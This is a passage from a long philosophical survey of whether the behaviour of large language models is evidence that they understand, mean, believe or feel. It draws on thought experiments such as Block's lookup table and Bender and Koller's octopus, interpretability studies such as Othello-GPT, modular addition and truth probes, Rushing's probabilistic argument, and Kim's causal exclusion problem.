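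No one could build the machine, because its table would be too large. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can produce 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, different strings of 100 tokens, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of those strings are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still too many to store. Block used a rough figure of 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, which gives 10⁷⁵ possible sequences of five sentences and 10¹⁵⁰⁰ for an hour's conversation. LLaMa-3.1-405B, at 16 bits per parameter, holds about 6.5 × 10¹² bits. When a model like this replies sensibly to a long message that nobody has written before, it must be computing the reply from something far more compact than a complete table. Investigators can therefore rule out the complete table as a rival explanation of a passed test.

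Block's Aunt Bertha machine is physically impossible, or nearly so, but his conceptual point holds because he was attacking a definition. If intelligence were the capacity to reply sensibly, an unintelligent thing with that capacity would be a contradiction, yet the machine can be described without contradiction. The machine is also a difficulty for Dennett, who holds that a system has beliefs if the intentional stance reliably predicts what it does. The stance would work very well on the machine. A follower of Dennett could accept that the machine has beliefs, or could add that an intelligent system must not rely on exhaustive storage. Block pointed out that adding this condition concedes his point, since the condition concerns what happens inside the system.

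*Behaviorism and psychologism* offers the behaviourist another way out. It holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. Behaviour would then be enough, provided that we looked at the right behaviour. One might suggest, for example, that a judge could expose the machine by talking for longer than an hour. Block answered this suggestion by pointing out that the programmers could prepare a table for any length of conversation, and that people can't talk for ever either.

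Inflationists who treat behaviour as evidence can accept everything Block says about definitions, because their inference only requires good conversation to be a reliable sign of intelligence in systems that might exist, and his machine could not exist. This reply works against his complete lookup table, but a smaller table is much harder to dismiss.

A language model can't store an answer to every possible question, but it has plenty of room for the answers to particular ones. A benchmark of 10,000 items, each 100 tokens long including its answer, would fit into about two megabytes. That is roughly one part in 400,000 of the space LLaMa's parameters would provide if a network could use them like a disk. Block suggested a hybrid machine that combined a modest number of stored conversations with the sort of tricks ELIZA used. He thought it might do as well as most people in a long Turing test,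 since people misread questions, get bored and ramble. A model that has memorised Sally's story and picked up a few rules for handling variations on it would be a hybrid of this kind. Such a hybrid could explain a good score even though the number of possible conversations is huge, because a test contains only a tiny sample of them. Investigators have to rule out this explanation by using items that the model is unlikely to have stored.

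### The octopus and the meaning of words

In 2020 the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. They distinguished form, such as marks on a page, from meaning, which they defined as a relation between form and something outside language, including what a speaker intends to communicate.

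They illustrated this with two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who telegraph each other through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but over time it learns which messages tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders itself. It copes well with small talk. When the islander describes a newly invented coconut catapult, the octopus can send back general praise. Then a bear attacks, and the islander, who has only a few sticks, asks for help making a weapon. The octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with anything in the world.

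The story supports two different claims. One is a prediction that a system trained only on form will fail at tasks sufficiently unlike anything in its training. The other is that such a system's words have no meaning for it, however well it performs.

The prediction looked good in 2020. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, a message about a bear and some sticks, and got useless replies. Current chatbots give sensible advice about the same emergency, but this is weak evidence against the prediction, because the octopus story has been online for years and there was already plenty of text about bears before it. Mathematical proofs are much stronger evidence, because by late 2026 language models had proved conjectures that had been open for decades, and they could not have copied those proofs from their training text. The prediction has failed as a forecast about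 systems that learn mostly from text.

Bender and Koller could fairly reply that these systems did not learn from form alone. Many of them also train on images, and developers use automatic checks to reward correct answers to maths and programming problems. Bender and Koller always allowed that a system might learn meaning if its training connected text to something else. Their original claim would then stand, but it would no longer apply to the models most people use.

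A cleaner test would use a system trained only on form. Kim describes a small model that was trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello and developed an internal representation of the board. Othello is far simpler than the world, but the result shows that sequences of symbols alone can contain more information about their subject than the octopus story suggests.

The prediction is also vague, since nobody has specified how different a task must be to count as sufficiently new. A critic could respond to each success by deciding that the task wasn't new enough. No result could then refute the prediction, so it would no longer be a claim about what models can do. To keep it testable, critics need to name the tasks before anyone runs the models on them.

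No such test could touch the claim about meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, defend a current version of it with two premises:

- Words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has the right kind of intentions.
- Language models can't plausibly have those intentions.

They support the first premise with sentences that have more than one meaning. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying kind of bat, and says that a bat is stuck in the window. Her listeners can see that it is a cricket bat and assume she means that, but most people would judge that she has said something false. So the meaning of "bat" depends on what she intended. If a language model produced the same sentence without any such intention, nothing would settle which kind of bat the sentence was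 about.

Many words are not ambiguous in this way, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the point applies to them too. Marks and sounds have no meaning in themselves, and a community could have adopted any of countless conventions for using them. "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in Britain and footwear in Canada, and the speaker's intention helps determine which convention applies.

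Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model's outputs have no literal meaning of their own, though they accept that the outputs seem meaningful and that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from them. Their argument does not predict that a model will fail at any task. Even a model that answered every question correctly would therefore give them no reason to change their minds, as long as they still thought it lacked intentions.

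Inflationists have two main replies. The first appeals to deference. People can use the name "Aristotle" without ever having met him because they rely on other people's use of it, and perhaps a model's words get their meaning from the linguistic community in the same way. According to Kim, Borg defends a version of this view on which the outputs have meaning but the model has no original mental content. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that deference doesn't remove the need for intentions. If Sita repeats an ambiguous remark about bats that she overheard, its meaning depends on what the original speaker intended. That answer is persuasive for repeated remarks like Sita's, but less so for a word like "photosynthesis", which has a settled use that a newcomer can rely on.

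The other reply is to challenge the premise that models have no intentions. Cappelen and Dever reason in the opposite direction, from the observation that ChatGPT answers questions to the conclusion that it has intentions. One reason Hattiangadi and Schoubye give for their premise is that models train on text alone and so have no information about what words refer to, but that description doesn't fit models trained on images. A model that writes about a bat in a window may also mention its wings and suggest calling an animal rescue service. Someone who identifies intentions by their role in guiding behaviour will see this as a sign that the model meant the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument can't rule that out, because the absence of intentions is one of its premises, so it gives no independent reason to deny that models have mental states.

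Sceptics also disagree about whether a connection to the world would help. Searle considered a robot whose program receives signals from a television camera, and argued that the person in the room would only receive more symbols, without knowing that they came from a camera. If he is right, training a language model on images would not give it understanding, whereas Bender and Koller's argument leaves open that it might.

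### The gaming problem and mimicry

Unlike the arguments so far, which concern what understanding and meaning are, the gaming problem concerns how much we can learn about a system trained on human text from its behaviour. Philosophers first raised it about sentience, the capacity to have feelings such as pain and pleasure. Google engineer Blake Lemoine had suggested that the company's language model LaMDA might have feelings. Built In's *Testing for Sentience in AI* gives two possible explanations for the signs that impressed people like him. The system might be sentient, or it might have learned to persuade us that it is.

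Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch, in an account published in York University's YFile (2023), note that the system need not intend to deceive anyone. In their view, if engineers reproduced the functional organisation of a biological brain in a computer, the change of material would be no good reason to dismiss the possibility of sentience. But language models work differently, by finding patterns in an enormous body of human writing.

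The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober reach a similar conclusion in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*. They argue that if aliens behaved in ways as sophisticated as ours, we should assume they were conscious. Otherwise, humans would be extraordinarily lucky to be conscious when beings elsewhere with equally complex behaviour are not. They argue that this assumption does not apply to systems that people have designed to mimic the superficial signs of consciousness. In *New in Draft*, Schwitzgebel counts current language models such as ChatGPT and Claude among these systems.

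Like Maudlin's comparison with imitation fruit, the mimicry argument removes a reason for thinking that language models are conscious, but it doesn't show that they aren't. Pober and Schwitzgebel (2024) also note that it does not apply to AI built on other principles. It would not apply, for example, to a machine that began to describe experiences of its own without ever having encountered human descriptions of experience.

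Both arguments concern the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the sign if the capacity is absent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a certain kind of conversation a model that feels pain would report pain 95% of the time, and a model that feels nothing would report it 90% of the time because people in its training text so often report pain in such conversations. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so the report is almost no evidence of pain.

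Reports of feelings suffer most from this problem, because they are common in human writing and there is no independent way to check them. Birch, quoted in Scientific American's *Could Pain Help Test AI for Sentience?*, says that a model that reports pain may simply be mimicking what it expects a person to find satisfying. Denials have the same problem, since developers can train a model to say that it has no feelings whether or not it has any.

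One response is to look for signs that a model is sincere. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience* (2026) describes a method that asks models whether they are conscious, then uses classifiers trained on their internal activations to estimate whether they treat their own answers as true. This could help distinguish sincere reports from insincere ones, but a model could sincerely report a mistaken view of itself that it picked up from human writing.

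Tasks that imitation can't solve are at the other extreme. A proof of an open conjecture has to be correct, not just sound like mathematics. Suppose a model that reasons well has a 5% chance of finding a particular proof, and one that only imitates mathematical writing has a 0.01% chance. A correct proof then has a likelihood ratio of 500, and it would raise the probability that the model can reason from 0.2 to above 0.99, even though good reasoners usually fail to find one. False-belief stories are in between, because they have definite right answers but human writing contains many examples of them.

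Inflationists have a good reply to the gaming problem when the capacity is reasoning, and a weaker one when it is feeling. A guest interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez compared training with evolution, which selected people for reproducing but also gave them many other capacities, including consciousness. Training a model to predict the next token might likewise give it sophisticated mental capacities. The comparison shows that the training goal doesn't rule such capacities out, but it gives no reason to think that they are present. To judge that, we need to know whether a model could produce the same behaviour without them. Someone who can't add can still copy the look of a page of sums, but getting new sums right time after time requires some method of working them out. Describing toothache is more like copying the page, since a writer who has never had toothache can produce a convincing description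 from other people's.

Success on a task that rules out imitation may still not establish the capacity that an inflationist has in mind. The invented figures for the proof compared a reasoner only with an imitator. A program that mechanically checked billions of possible steps might find the same proof, and no one could tell from the proof alone whether reasoning or search had produced it.

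## The case that behaviour counts only with a theory or a look inside

To learn whether a proof came from reasoning or mechanical search, researchers could examine the system that produced it. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists think the same applies to mental capacities in general. In their view, good answers are evidence of understanding only once we have reason to think the system has the right kind of inner organisation. That reason might come from a theory of what understanding requires, together with grounds for thinking the system meets the requirement, or from examining the system's internals.

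Defenders of this middle position agree with Turing that behaviour can count in a machine's favour, but they don't think it can do so on its own. They agree with Searle that it matters how a program works, but they think facts about its workings can support the claim that it has a mental capacity as well as undermine it.

In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) gives an example of why behavioural evidence might not be enough on its own. A network sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly. Its answers conform to the rule that animals with pointy ears are cats and animals with floppy ears are dogs, but they conform equally well to a rule about slit and round pupils. Testing the network on a picture of a dog with pointy ears would show which of these two rules its answers fit, but they would still fit many other rules. Budding therefore distinguishes conforming to a rule from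 having tacit knowledge of it, a concept from the philosopher Martin Davies. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if something inside the system embodies the rule and causes the behaviour that conforms to it.

A language model can have tacit knowledge of a fact in the same sense. In one experiment that Budding describes, researchers located the part of a model that linked the Eiffel Tower to Paris and altered it to link the tower to Berlin. The model then wrote that someone walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate. If it had stored each sentence about the tower separately, changing one would not have changed the others. The result suggests that a single internal structure underlies many answers, although Budding regards the evidence as preliminary.

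### Three tiers of understanding

Most findings of this kind come from mechanistic interpretability, which reverse-engineers the computations inside neural networks. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use these findings in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* to distinguish three tiers of understanding. They start from the idea, common among philosophers, that understanding something means grasping how its parts or instances are connected.

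The lowest tier is conceptual understanding, which connects different descriptions of the same thing. As a model processes text, its units produce numbers called activations. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet that appeared when the input concerned the Golden Gate Bridge, whether in English, in another language or in a picture. The pattern reached full strength only for that bridge, so it didn't represent bridges or landmarks in general. When the researchers set the pattern to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

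State-of-the-world understanding, the middle tier, connects concepts into facts and tracks those facts as they change. Beckmann and Queloz's main evidence for it is a small model that follows the pieces on an Othello board.

The highest tier is principled understanding, which unites many facts under a rule. Here the evidence comes from the small networks that learned modular addition, which first memorised their sums and later formed a general method. In one experiment the numbers wrapped round at 113, so that 55 + 71 = 126 became 13. Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out the method by examining the network's internal parameters. The network represents each number n as an angle of 2πn ÷ 113 around a circle, and adds two angles with a standard identity from trigonometry and its counterpart for sines:

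cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

Because angles repeat after a full turn, the network never has to subtract 113. To find the answer to a + b, it gives every candidate c a score:

score(c) = cos(2πk(a + b − c) ÷ 113)

For 55 + 71, the score is highest at c = 13. But with k = 1, the wrong answers 12 and 14 score 0.998 of the maximum, which is too close to rule them out reliably. The network therefore adds up the scores for five values of k, and only the right answer scores high for all five.

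This finding rules out memorisation as the explanation of the network's success on new sums. Whether it shows that the network understands arithmetic depends on what understanding requires. A pocket calculator has a general method for addition too, and few people think it understands arithmetic. Beckmann and Queloz can reply that the network found its method by compressing many separate examples into one principle, whereas engineers built the calculator's method in. That difference is real, but it will not satisfy someone who thinks understanding also requires knowing what numbers are for.

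### The Othello experiments

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A single move can flip discs in several directions, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show who holds each square.

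Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on nothing but lists of moves. They left out every game that followed one particular opening move, about a quarter of the possible games. The model still predicted legal moves in those games, so it was not simply recalling games from its training. It might nonetheless have relied on superficial regularities in the lists, and to find out, the researchers used a method called probing:

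1. Run the model on many games and record its activations.
2. Label each record with the true state of a square: black, white or empty.
3. Train a second, much smaller program, the probe, to predict the label from the activations alone.
4. Test the probe on games that it has not seen.

The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and classifies a positive total as "present" and a negative one as "absent". Linear probes were at first bad at reading the Othello board from the model's activations. A more complex probe got only 1.7% of squares wrong, but a complex probe may compute much of the answer itself. Nanda and colleagues then labelled discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of by colour, and linear probes were almost perfectly accurate. The earlier linear probes had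 failed because they were looking for the wrong concept. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a representation.

A successful probe can also mislead. Goldstein and Levinstein point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the activations might contain only the history of moves. The probe could have learned the rules of Othello during its own training and worked out the board from that history, even if the model never did.

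To rule this out, both teams changed the model's activations so that they encoded a different board, for instance with one disc's colour flipped, while leaving the list of moves unchanged. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board but illegal on the real one. If the model had not been using its representation of the board, changing that representation should not have shifted its predictions to match the altered board.

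The model relies on more than its representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues found that its use of this representation seemed to weaken near the end of a game, when simpler rules may do nearly as well. Later researchers found local rules for particular squares, and units that track how far the game has progressed. Othello is also a closed world in which everything relevant follows from the list of moves. Beckmann and Queloz accept that tracking 64 squares doesn't show that a model can track the noisy, open-ended world outside the game.

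### From representations to beliefs and desires

According to Goldstein and Levinstein, having beliefs and desires requires internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act. Even a perfect representation of the board would not mean that Othello-GPT wants to win. Li's team trained one version on random legal moves, and its skill is predicting which moves are legal.

For the first condition, they argue that language models satisfy, to a substantial degree, five requirements drawn from the main philosophical theories of representation. Depending on the theory, a representation must carry information about the world, influence behaviour, take part in recognisable reasoning, mirror the structure of what it represents, or owe its role to a process of selection. The Othello experiments are evidence that models meet the first two. For the last, they compare training with natural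 selection, because training keeps whatever settings reduce the model's errors.

Goldstein and Levinstein leave the second condition open. A desire explains why an agent does one thing instead of another, so the agent must behave somewhat consistently. They ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by the pursuit of goals. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive but inconclusive. The condition is hard to meet for a chatbot that plays whatever character its user requests. If its apparent goals change with the wording of the prompt, it may have no desires even if it represents the world well.

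This method is almost the reverse of Cappelen and Dever's, since it starts from theories of belief and desire and checks whether a model meets their requirements. But looking inside the model isn't enough to check the second condition, because a disposition to act shows up in behaviour.

### Many mechanisms in one model

In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, a sequel to their account of the three tiers, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue that Othello-GPT's mixture of board-tracking and local rules is typical of language models. They think a model contains many mechanisms of uneven quality that work side by side on the same task. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the total is near 92, and another works out from the last digits that it ends in 5. Together, these results give 95.

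This makes both successes and failures harder to interpret. One team trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, and it did so reliably. The team then found that it relied partly on actors' names, because some had appeared mostly in favourable reviews and others mostly in unfavourable ones. Swapping the names often reversed the classification.

A language model can fail a task despite having a sound method for it. Researchers have found a mechanism in language models that correctly uses an argument's form alone to check whether it is valid. Other mechanisms respond to whether the sentences are believable, and they can outweigh it. The model is then more likely to reject a valid argument about apples being institutions than one about apples being fruit. In a separate experiment, on balancing brackets, strengthening the reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from about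 zero to nearly 100%. Such results support Millière and Rathkopf's complaint that researchers too rarely ask whether a model has failed despite having the capacity.

Sometimes researchers can trace which mechanisms produced a particular answer. A team at Anthropic described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, severe pain and abnormal liver tests to Claude 3.5 Haiku, and asked which other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model sensibly suggested visual disturbances. It could have done so because those words often occur together in medical writing, or by identifying preeclampsia and recalling its other symptoms. The tracing showed that internal states representing preeclampsia played a large part. When the team suppressed them, the leading suggestion became decreased appetite, a sign of the model's alternative diagnosis. This is good evidence of how the model reached this answer,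 but weaker evidence of how it would reach an answer about another patient. The tracing also relies on a simplified copy of the model that leaves some of the computation unexplained.

Queloz and Beckmann conclude that a model understands what it is doing in a given case when its output is produced by "sound circuitry", meaning mechanisms whose structure matches what matters in the task. The case must activate those mechanisms, the model must apply them to it correctly, and they must control the answer. A claim that a model understands medicine should therefore specify the tasks and the range of cases it covers.

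They also warn against two mistakes in reading internal findings. The first is to conclude that a model lacks understanding in the cases where it doesn't use a sound mechanism that researchers have found. The model may be using another sound mechanism in those cases. Twenty searches of GPT-2 found several circuits for the same task, with little overlap between them. The second mistake is to conclude that a whole performance is shallow because part of it relies on a shortcut. An estimate of 92 is a poor way to add 36 and 59 on its own, but it is a useful part of a method that works. Anyone who appeals to an undiscovered sound mechanism still needs evidence that it exists.

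Deflationists might accept all these findings but refuse to call what they describe understanding. Queloz and Beckmann reply that a doctor deciding whether to trust a model's diagnosis must know whether the model follows the causes of a disease or only the wording of its description. They think this distinction is the same as the one between understanding and parroting. Their reply shows that users need such a distinction, but doctors also distinguish accurate thermometers from faulty ones without thinking that either kind understands temperature. The case for calling what the model does understanding has to rest on how rich and general the mechanisms are.

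### Is behaviour worthless without a theory?

Some sceptics seem to hold a stricter version of the middle position, that behaviour is no evidence for a capacity unless there is a theoretical reason to think it relevant. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, attributes this rule to Bender and Koller and to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. The rule is meant to guard against the human tendency to attribute minds too readily. It would also undermine a common safety practice, since organisations such as METR test models for dangerous abilities, including deception, largely by observing what the models do.

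Anyone who would lower their estimate of the probability that a model has a capacity after it fails a test must raise that estimate after it passes. Suppose the estimate starts at 0.3, the model has an even chance of passing, and a failure would lower the estimate to 0.1. A pass must then raise it to 0.5, because the two possible new estimates have to average 0.3. A crude form of the rule, that success shows nothing while failure shows that the capacity is missing, is therefore inconsistent.

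Rushing thinks the sceptics mean something more reasonable, and states it with three letters. H is the hypothesis that a system has the capacity, E is success on a test, and A is a theoretical feature such as grounding, a connection between the system's words and the things they stand for. The rule then amounts to four conditions:

1. P(H | E) = P(H). If we don't know whether the system is grounded, success leaves the probability of the capacity unchanged.
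2. P(H | E, A) > P(H | A). In a grounded system, success counts in favour of the capacity.
3. P(H | not-E, not-A) < P(H | not-A). In an ungrounded system, failure counts against it.
4. P(H | E, A) > P(H | E). Learning that a successful system is grounded makes the capacity more probable.

Each condition sounds sensible, but together they imply that P(A | not-E) > P(A | E), so that a system is more likely to be grounded if it fails the test than if it passes. The proof needs a letter for each of six probabilities:

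- p = P(H | E, A) and q = P(H | E, not-A)
- r = P(H | not-E, A) and s = P(H | not-E, not-A)
- x = P(A | E) and y = P(A | not-E)

It then takes five steps:

1. P(H | A) is a weighted average of p and r. By condition 2, p is above that average, so p > r.
2. P(H | not-A) is a weighted average of q and s. By condition 3, s is below that average, so q > s.
3. P(H | E) is a weighted average of p and q. By condition 4, p is above that average, so p > q.
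4. By condition 1, success leaves the probability of H unchanged. Failure must then leave it unchanged too, so xp + (1 − x)q = yr + (1 − y)s.
5. Suppose that x were at least as large as y. Since p > q, the left side would be at least yp + (1 − y)q. Since p > r and q > s, that would be greater than yr + (1 − y)s, which is the right side. But the two sides are equal, so x must be smaller than y.

To illustrate the result with invented numbers, suppose the probability of the capacity is 0.3 whether the system passes or fails, and depends on grounding as follows.

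| Probability of the capacity | Grounded | Not grounded |
|---|---|---|
| After success | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| After failure | 0.6 | 0.05 |

Let x be the proportion of successful systems that are grounded, and y the proportion of failing systems that are grounded. After success, 0.8x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.3, so x = 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.29. After failure, 0.6y + 0.05(1 − y) = 0.3, so y = 0.25 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.45. Success goes with a higher probability of the capacity among both grounded and ungrounded systems. Since the capacity is rare among ungrounded systems, the overall probability can stay at 0.3 only if successful systems are more often ungrounded than failing ones.

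Rushing calls this absurd because it implies that a dustbin becomes more likely to have grounding when it fails to answer a question, and that a student becomes less likely to have it when they answer. The result also conflicts with the sceptics' own belief that grounding helps produce good behaviour.

Rushing argues that a sceptic trying to avoid this problem can drop only the first condition. Without condition 2, coherent speech from a grounded person could count against their understanding. Without condition 3, an ungrounded table's failure to reply could make it more likely that the table understands English. Without condition 4, learning that a successful system was grounded might not count in favour of its understanding. Dropping condition 1 means accepting that behaviour is evidence, and so giving up the rule.

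Rushing moves too quickly over condition 3. Someone who thinks nothing can understand without grounding would put 0 in both cells of the right-hand column. Failure could not lower a probability of 0, so condition 3 would be false, and nothing strange would follow about tables. But the rule would still give the odd result, because with the other figures unchanged, the probability of grounding is 0.3 ÷ 0.8 = 0.375 after success and 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5 after failure.

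Sceptics have two better options. The first is to be certain that language models lack grounding. The theorem applies only to people who are unsure, because success and failure can't change the probability of grounding for someone who is already certain. The drawback is that the sceptics' conclusion then rests entirely on theory, and no behaviour could count for or against it. The second is to treat the rule as a precaution. A judge may keep a defendant's previous convictions from a jury, even if they are relevant, because jurors would give them too much weight. Sceptics could likewise advise people to ignore their impressions of a chatbot. That is reasonable advice about casual conversation, but it gives researchers little reason to ignore a carefully controlled test.

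A more moderate sceptic might say that behaviour without theory is slight evidence. Let ε be the small amount by which success raises the probability of the capacity, so that ε = P(H | E) − P(H). Since P(H) is an average over success and failure, it follows that

P(H | E) − P(H | not-E) = ε ÷ P(not-E)

Rushing thinks this leads to a dilemma. If the right side is close to zero, success and failure lead to nearly the same probability, and in most cases failure will again favour grounding. If it isn't, failure must be very rare, and the sceptic has to regard writing poems and solving mathematical problems as common behaviour in the world.

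The moderate rule can survive this dilemma. Take a sceptic who thinks that understanding is impossible without grounding, and that a model has a 5% chance of being grounded if it passes and a 4% chance if it fails. Multiplying these by the earlier figures of 0.8 and 0.6 gives a probability of understanding of 0.04 after success and 0.024 after failure. If half of all models pass, the probability before the test is 0.032, so success raises it by only 0.008. The rise is slight mainly because the sceptic's initial estimate was so low. The same sceptic should respond more strongly to a success that ungrounded models would almost never achieve. Success also makes grounding more likely, as it should. The other half of the dilemma is not absurd for language models either, since nearly all of them now write fluent poems.

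Rushing recommends keeping several theories of how a behaviour might arise, giving each a probability, and revising those probabilities as results come in. For example, if models that lack a supposedly essential feature keep succeeding at tasks thought to require it, it becomes less probable that the feature is essential. This approach keeps the most plausible part of the middle position, that the weight of behaviour depends on what we think produces it, but drops the idea that behaviour has no weight until the theory is settled.

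### Why a look inside needs behaviour

Theory and internal evidence may in turn depend on behavioural evidence. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that internal methods can't identify beliefs without tests of behaviour in varied contexts.

Their main example is the truth probe. Researchers record a model's activations for sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican", label each sentence true or false, and train a probe to predict the labels from the activations. If the probe works on new sentences, it may have found the model's own record of which statements are true, which would be a promising candidate for a belief. Azaria and Mitchell trained an early truth probe on affirmative sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that it did not work on sentences containing a negation, so it had detected something that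 correlated with truth only in some kinds of sentence.

Later work fixed much of the problem. Marks and Tegmark found a pattern in larger models that separated true from false statements across different sets of sentences, and by altering it they could make a model treat a true statement as false. Bürger and colleagues found two patterns, one that follows truth in general and one that also depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences cannot tell the two apart. These advances used internal methods, but researchers needed a wider range of sentences to find the flaw.

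A probe trained to detect truth might instead pick up a property that overlaps with it, such as expert agreement, since experts accept most of the true statements in a training set. Researchers can partly deal with this by including true statements that experts don't accept or false ones that they do, but they have to think of the alternative property first.

Friedman and Duede consider acceptance a harder case. Accepting a statement means treating it as settled when deciding how to act, whether or not one believes it. A defence lawyer may accept throughout a trial that the client is innocent, and reason from that assumption, while privately doubting it. Acceptance can guide behaviour, fit with other accepted statements and extend over many topics, so a state that passes the usual tests for belief could be acceptance. Belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts, whereas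 acceptance also varies with what is at stake. A probe trained on isolated sentences can't reveal this difference, because neither the evidence nor the stakes change.

This is a sound objection to the way researchers have usually used truth probes, but not to probing itself. An experimenter could hold the evidence for a statement constant, vary the consequences of being wrong, and record both the probe's reading and what the model does. The internal state would look more like belief if the reading stayed the same while the model became more cautious, and more like acceptance if both changed with the stakes. Friedman and Duede want research of roughly this kind, with internal tools in a supporting role.

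Cappelen and Dever go further and argue that finding an internal representation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a mental state. To show that it isn't necessary, they imagine a speaker whose brain contains a module that applies the full rules of grammar. Quick habits produce the speaker's sentences, and the module only occasionally checks and corrects those habits. A scientist who examined the brain during conversation would find only the habits, yet Cappelen and Dever think the speaker is still following the rules. They add that the module needn't be in the speaker's head, since other people could correct the habits instead.

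The example shows that researchers can miss a rule by looking in the wrong place or at the wrong time. Like the failure of the first linear probes on Othello, it is a reason for caution about negative findings. Internal evidence is still relevant, because the rule affects the speaker's habits through a process of correction that a scientist could study. The stronger claim, that the correction could come entirely from outside the speaker, assumes that part of a person's thinking can take place outside the person, which many philosophers would dispute.

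Cappelen and Dever's argument against sufficiency concerns image-recognition networks. Researchers sometimes generate the picture that most strongly activates a unit and, if it looks like a dog's snout, conclude that the unit detects snouts. Cappelen and Dever object that the picture is only an arrangement of pixels, and that the researchers are the ones calling it a snout. If a group of neurons in the shape of Argentina fired whenever you thought of Aristotle, it would not follow that you were thinking about Argentina.

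Interventions answer part of this objection. In Othello-GPT, researchers found activations that resembled a board, then changed them and predicted how the model's moves would change. That rules out the possibility that the state has no effect on the moves. It doesn't settle what the state represents, since a critic could describe it as a record of which moves may come next, without mentioning squares or discs. Inferring a state's content from its causal role requires a theory of representation, such as those that Goldstein and Levinstein survey. Cappelen and Dever allow that internal findings combined with such a theory could support conclusions about thought.

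The story of Sally and her marble illustrates the limits of each method. Success on stories with unfamiliar plots can rule out recall of the original, but a model with enough shortcuts might still answer correctly. A probe could show that a model's activations encode where Sally thinks the marble is, as distinct from where it is, without showing that the model uses this information. If altering those activations changed the answer from "basket" to "box" while the story stayed the same, this would show that the model uses the information, at least in the stories tested. Even then, the activations might encode an outdated location rather than Sally's belief specifically. To separate those possibilities, an experimenter would need to test stories about outdated photographs as well as outdated beliefs, and see whether altering the same activations affected both.

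## Whether a mechanical explanation excludes a mental one

Suppose researchers traced every step by which a language model got from Sally's story to the answer "basket". Some people would conclude that the model hadn't worked out what Sally believes, since the arithmetic alone explains its answer. Philosophers debated the same inference about people long before language models existed.

In 1968 the philosopher Norman Malcolm claimed that once physiology has explained why someone climbed a ladder, the climber's goals and beliefs cannot also explain it. Alvin Goldman soon replied that one action can have both explanations. Jaegwon Kim (not the Kim who wrote *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*) reopened the debate in *Mechanism, purpose, and explanatory exclusion* (1993). Kim's principle of explanatory exclusion holds that no event has more than one complete and independent explanation. Roughly,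 an explanation is complete if it names enough to bring the event about, and independent if it doesn't rest on the other explanation. These definitions can only be rough because, as *Kim on Causal Exclusion* points out, Kim admitted he had no exact account of the idea.

*Explanatory exclusion and mental explanation* (Moore, 2016) reconstructs Kim's two main arguments for the principle. The first is that a second complete explanation would be "excess baggage" under Ockham's razor, the rule against assuming more than we need. The second is that an explanation is correct only if it names a real cause, so if an event can have only one sufficient cause, it can have only one complete explanation. The claim that an event can have only one sufficient cause needs its own argument.

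### The causal exclusion argument

Kim's argument about causes starts from four claims that each seem plausible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* illustrates them with Jennie, who eats a peach:

- Mental causation: some events have mental causes. Jennie eats the peach because she wants one.
- Completeness: every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, one that is enough to bring it about. Jennie's arm moves because her muscles contract, and they contract because her motor neurons release neurotransmitters.
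- Distinctness: Jennie's desire is not the same thing as any of this physical activity.
- Exclusion: if an event has a sufficient cause, nothing else happening at that time also causes it, unless two separate processes happen to converge. Lightning might strike a house just as someone drops a lit match inside.

Completeness implies that the movement of Jennie's arm has a sufficient physical cause, and distinctness implies that her desire is not that cause. Her desire depends on her brain, so the two don't coincide by chance, as the lightning and the match do. Exclusion then implies that her desire doesn't move her arm, which contradicts mental causation. At least one of the four claims must therefore be false.

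Completeness, distinctness and exclusion are all hard to give up. The conservation laws of physics support completeness, and so does neuroscientists' success in finding the neural causes of behaviour. The usual argument for distinctness is that different physical states can underlie the same mental state. For example, a person and a shark may both be hungry for fish, although their brains are doing different things. The argument for exclusion is that billions of people act for reasons hundreds of times a day, and if each of those actions had two separate sufficient causes, there would be an implausible number of coincidences.

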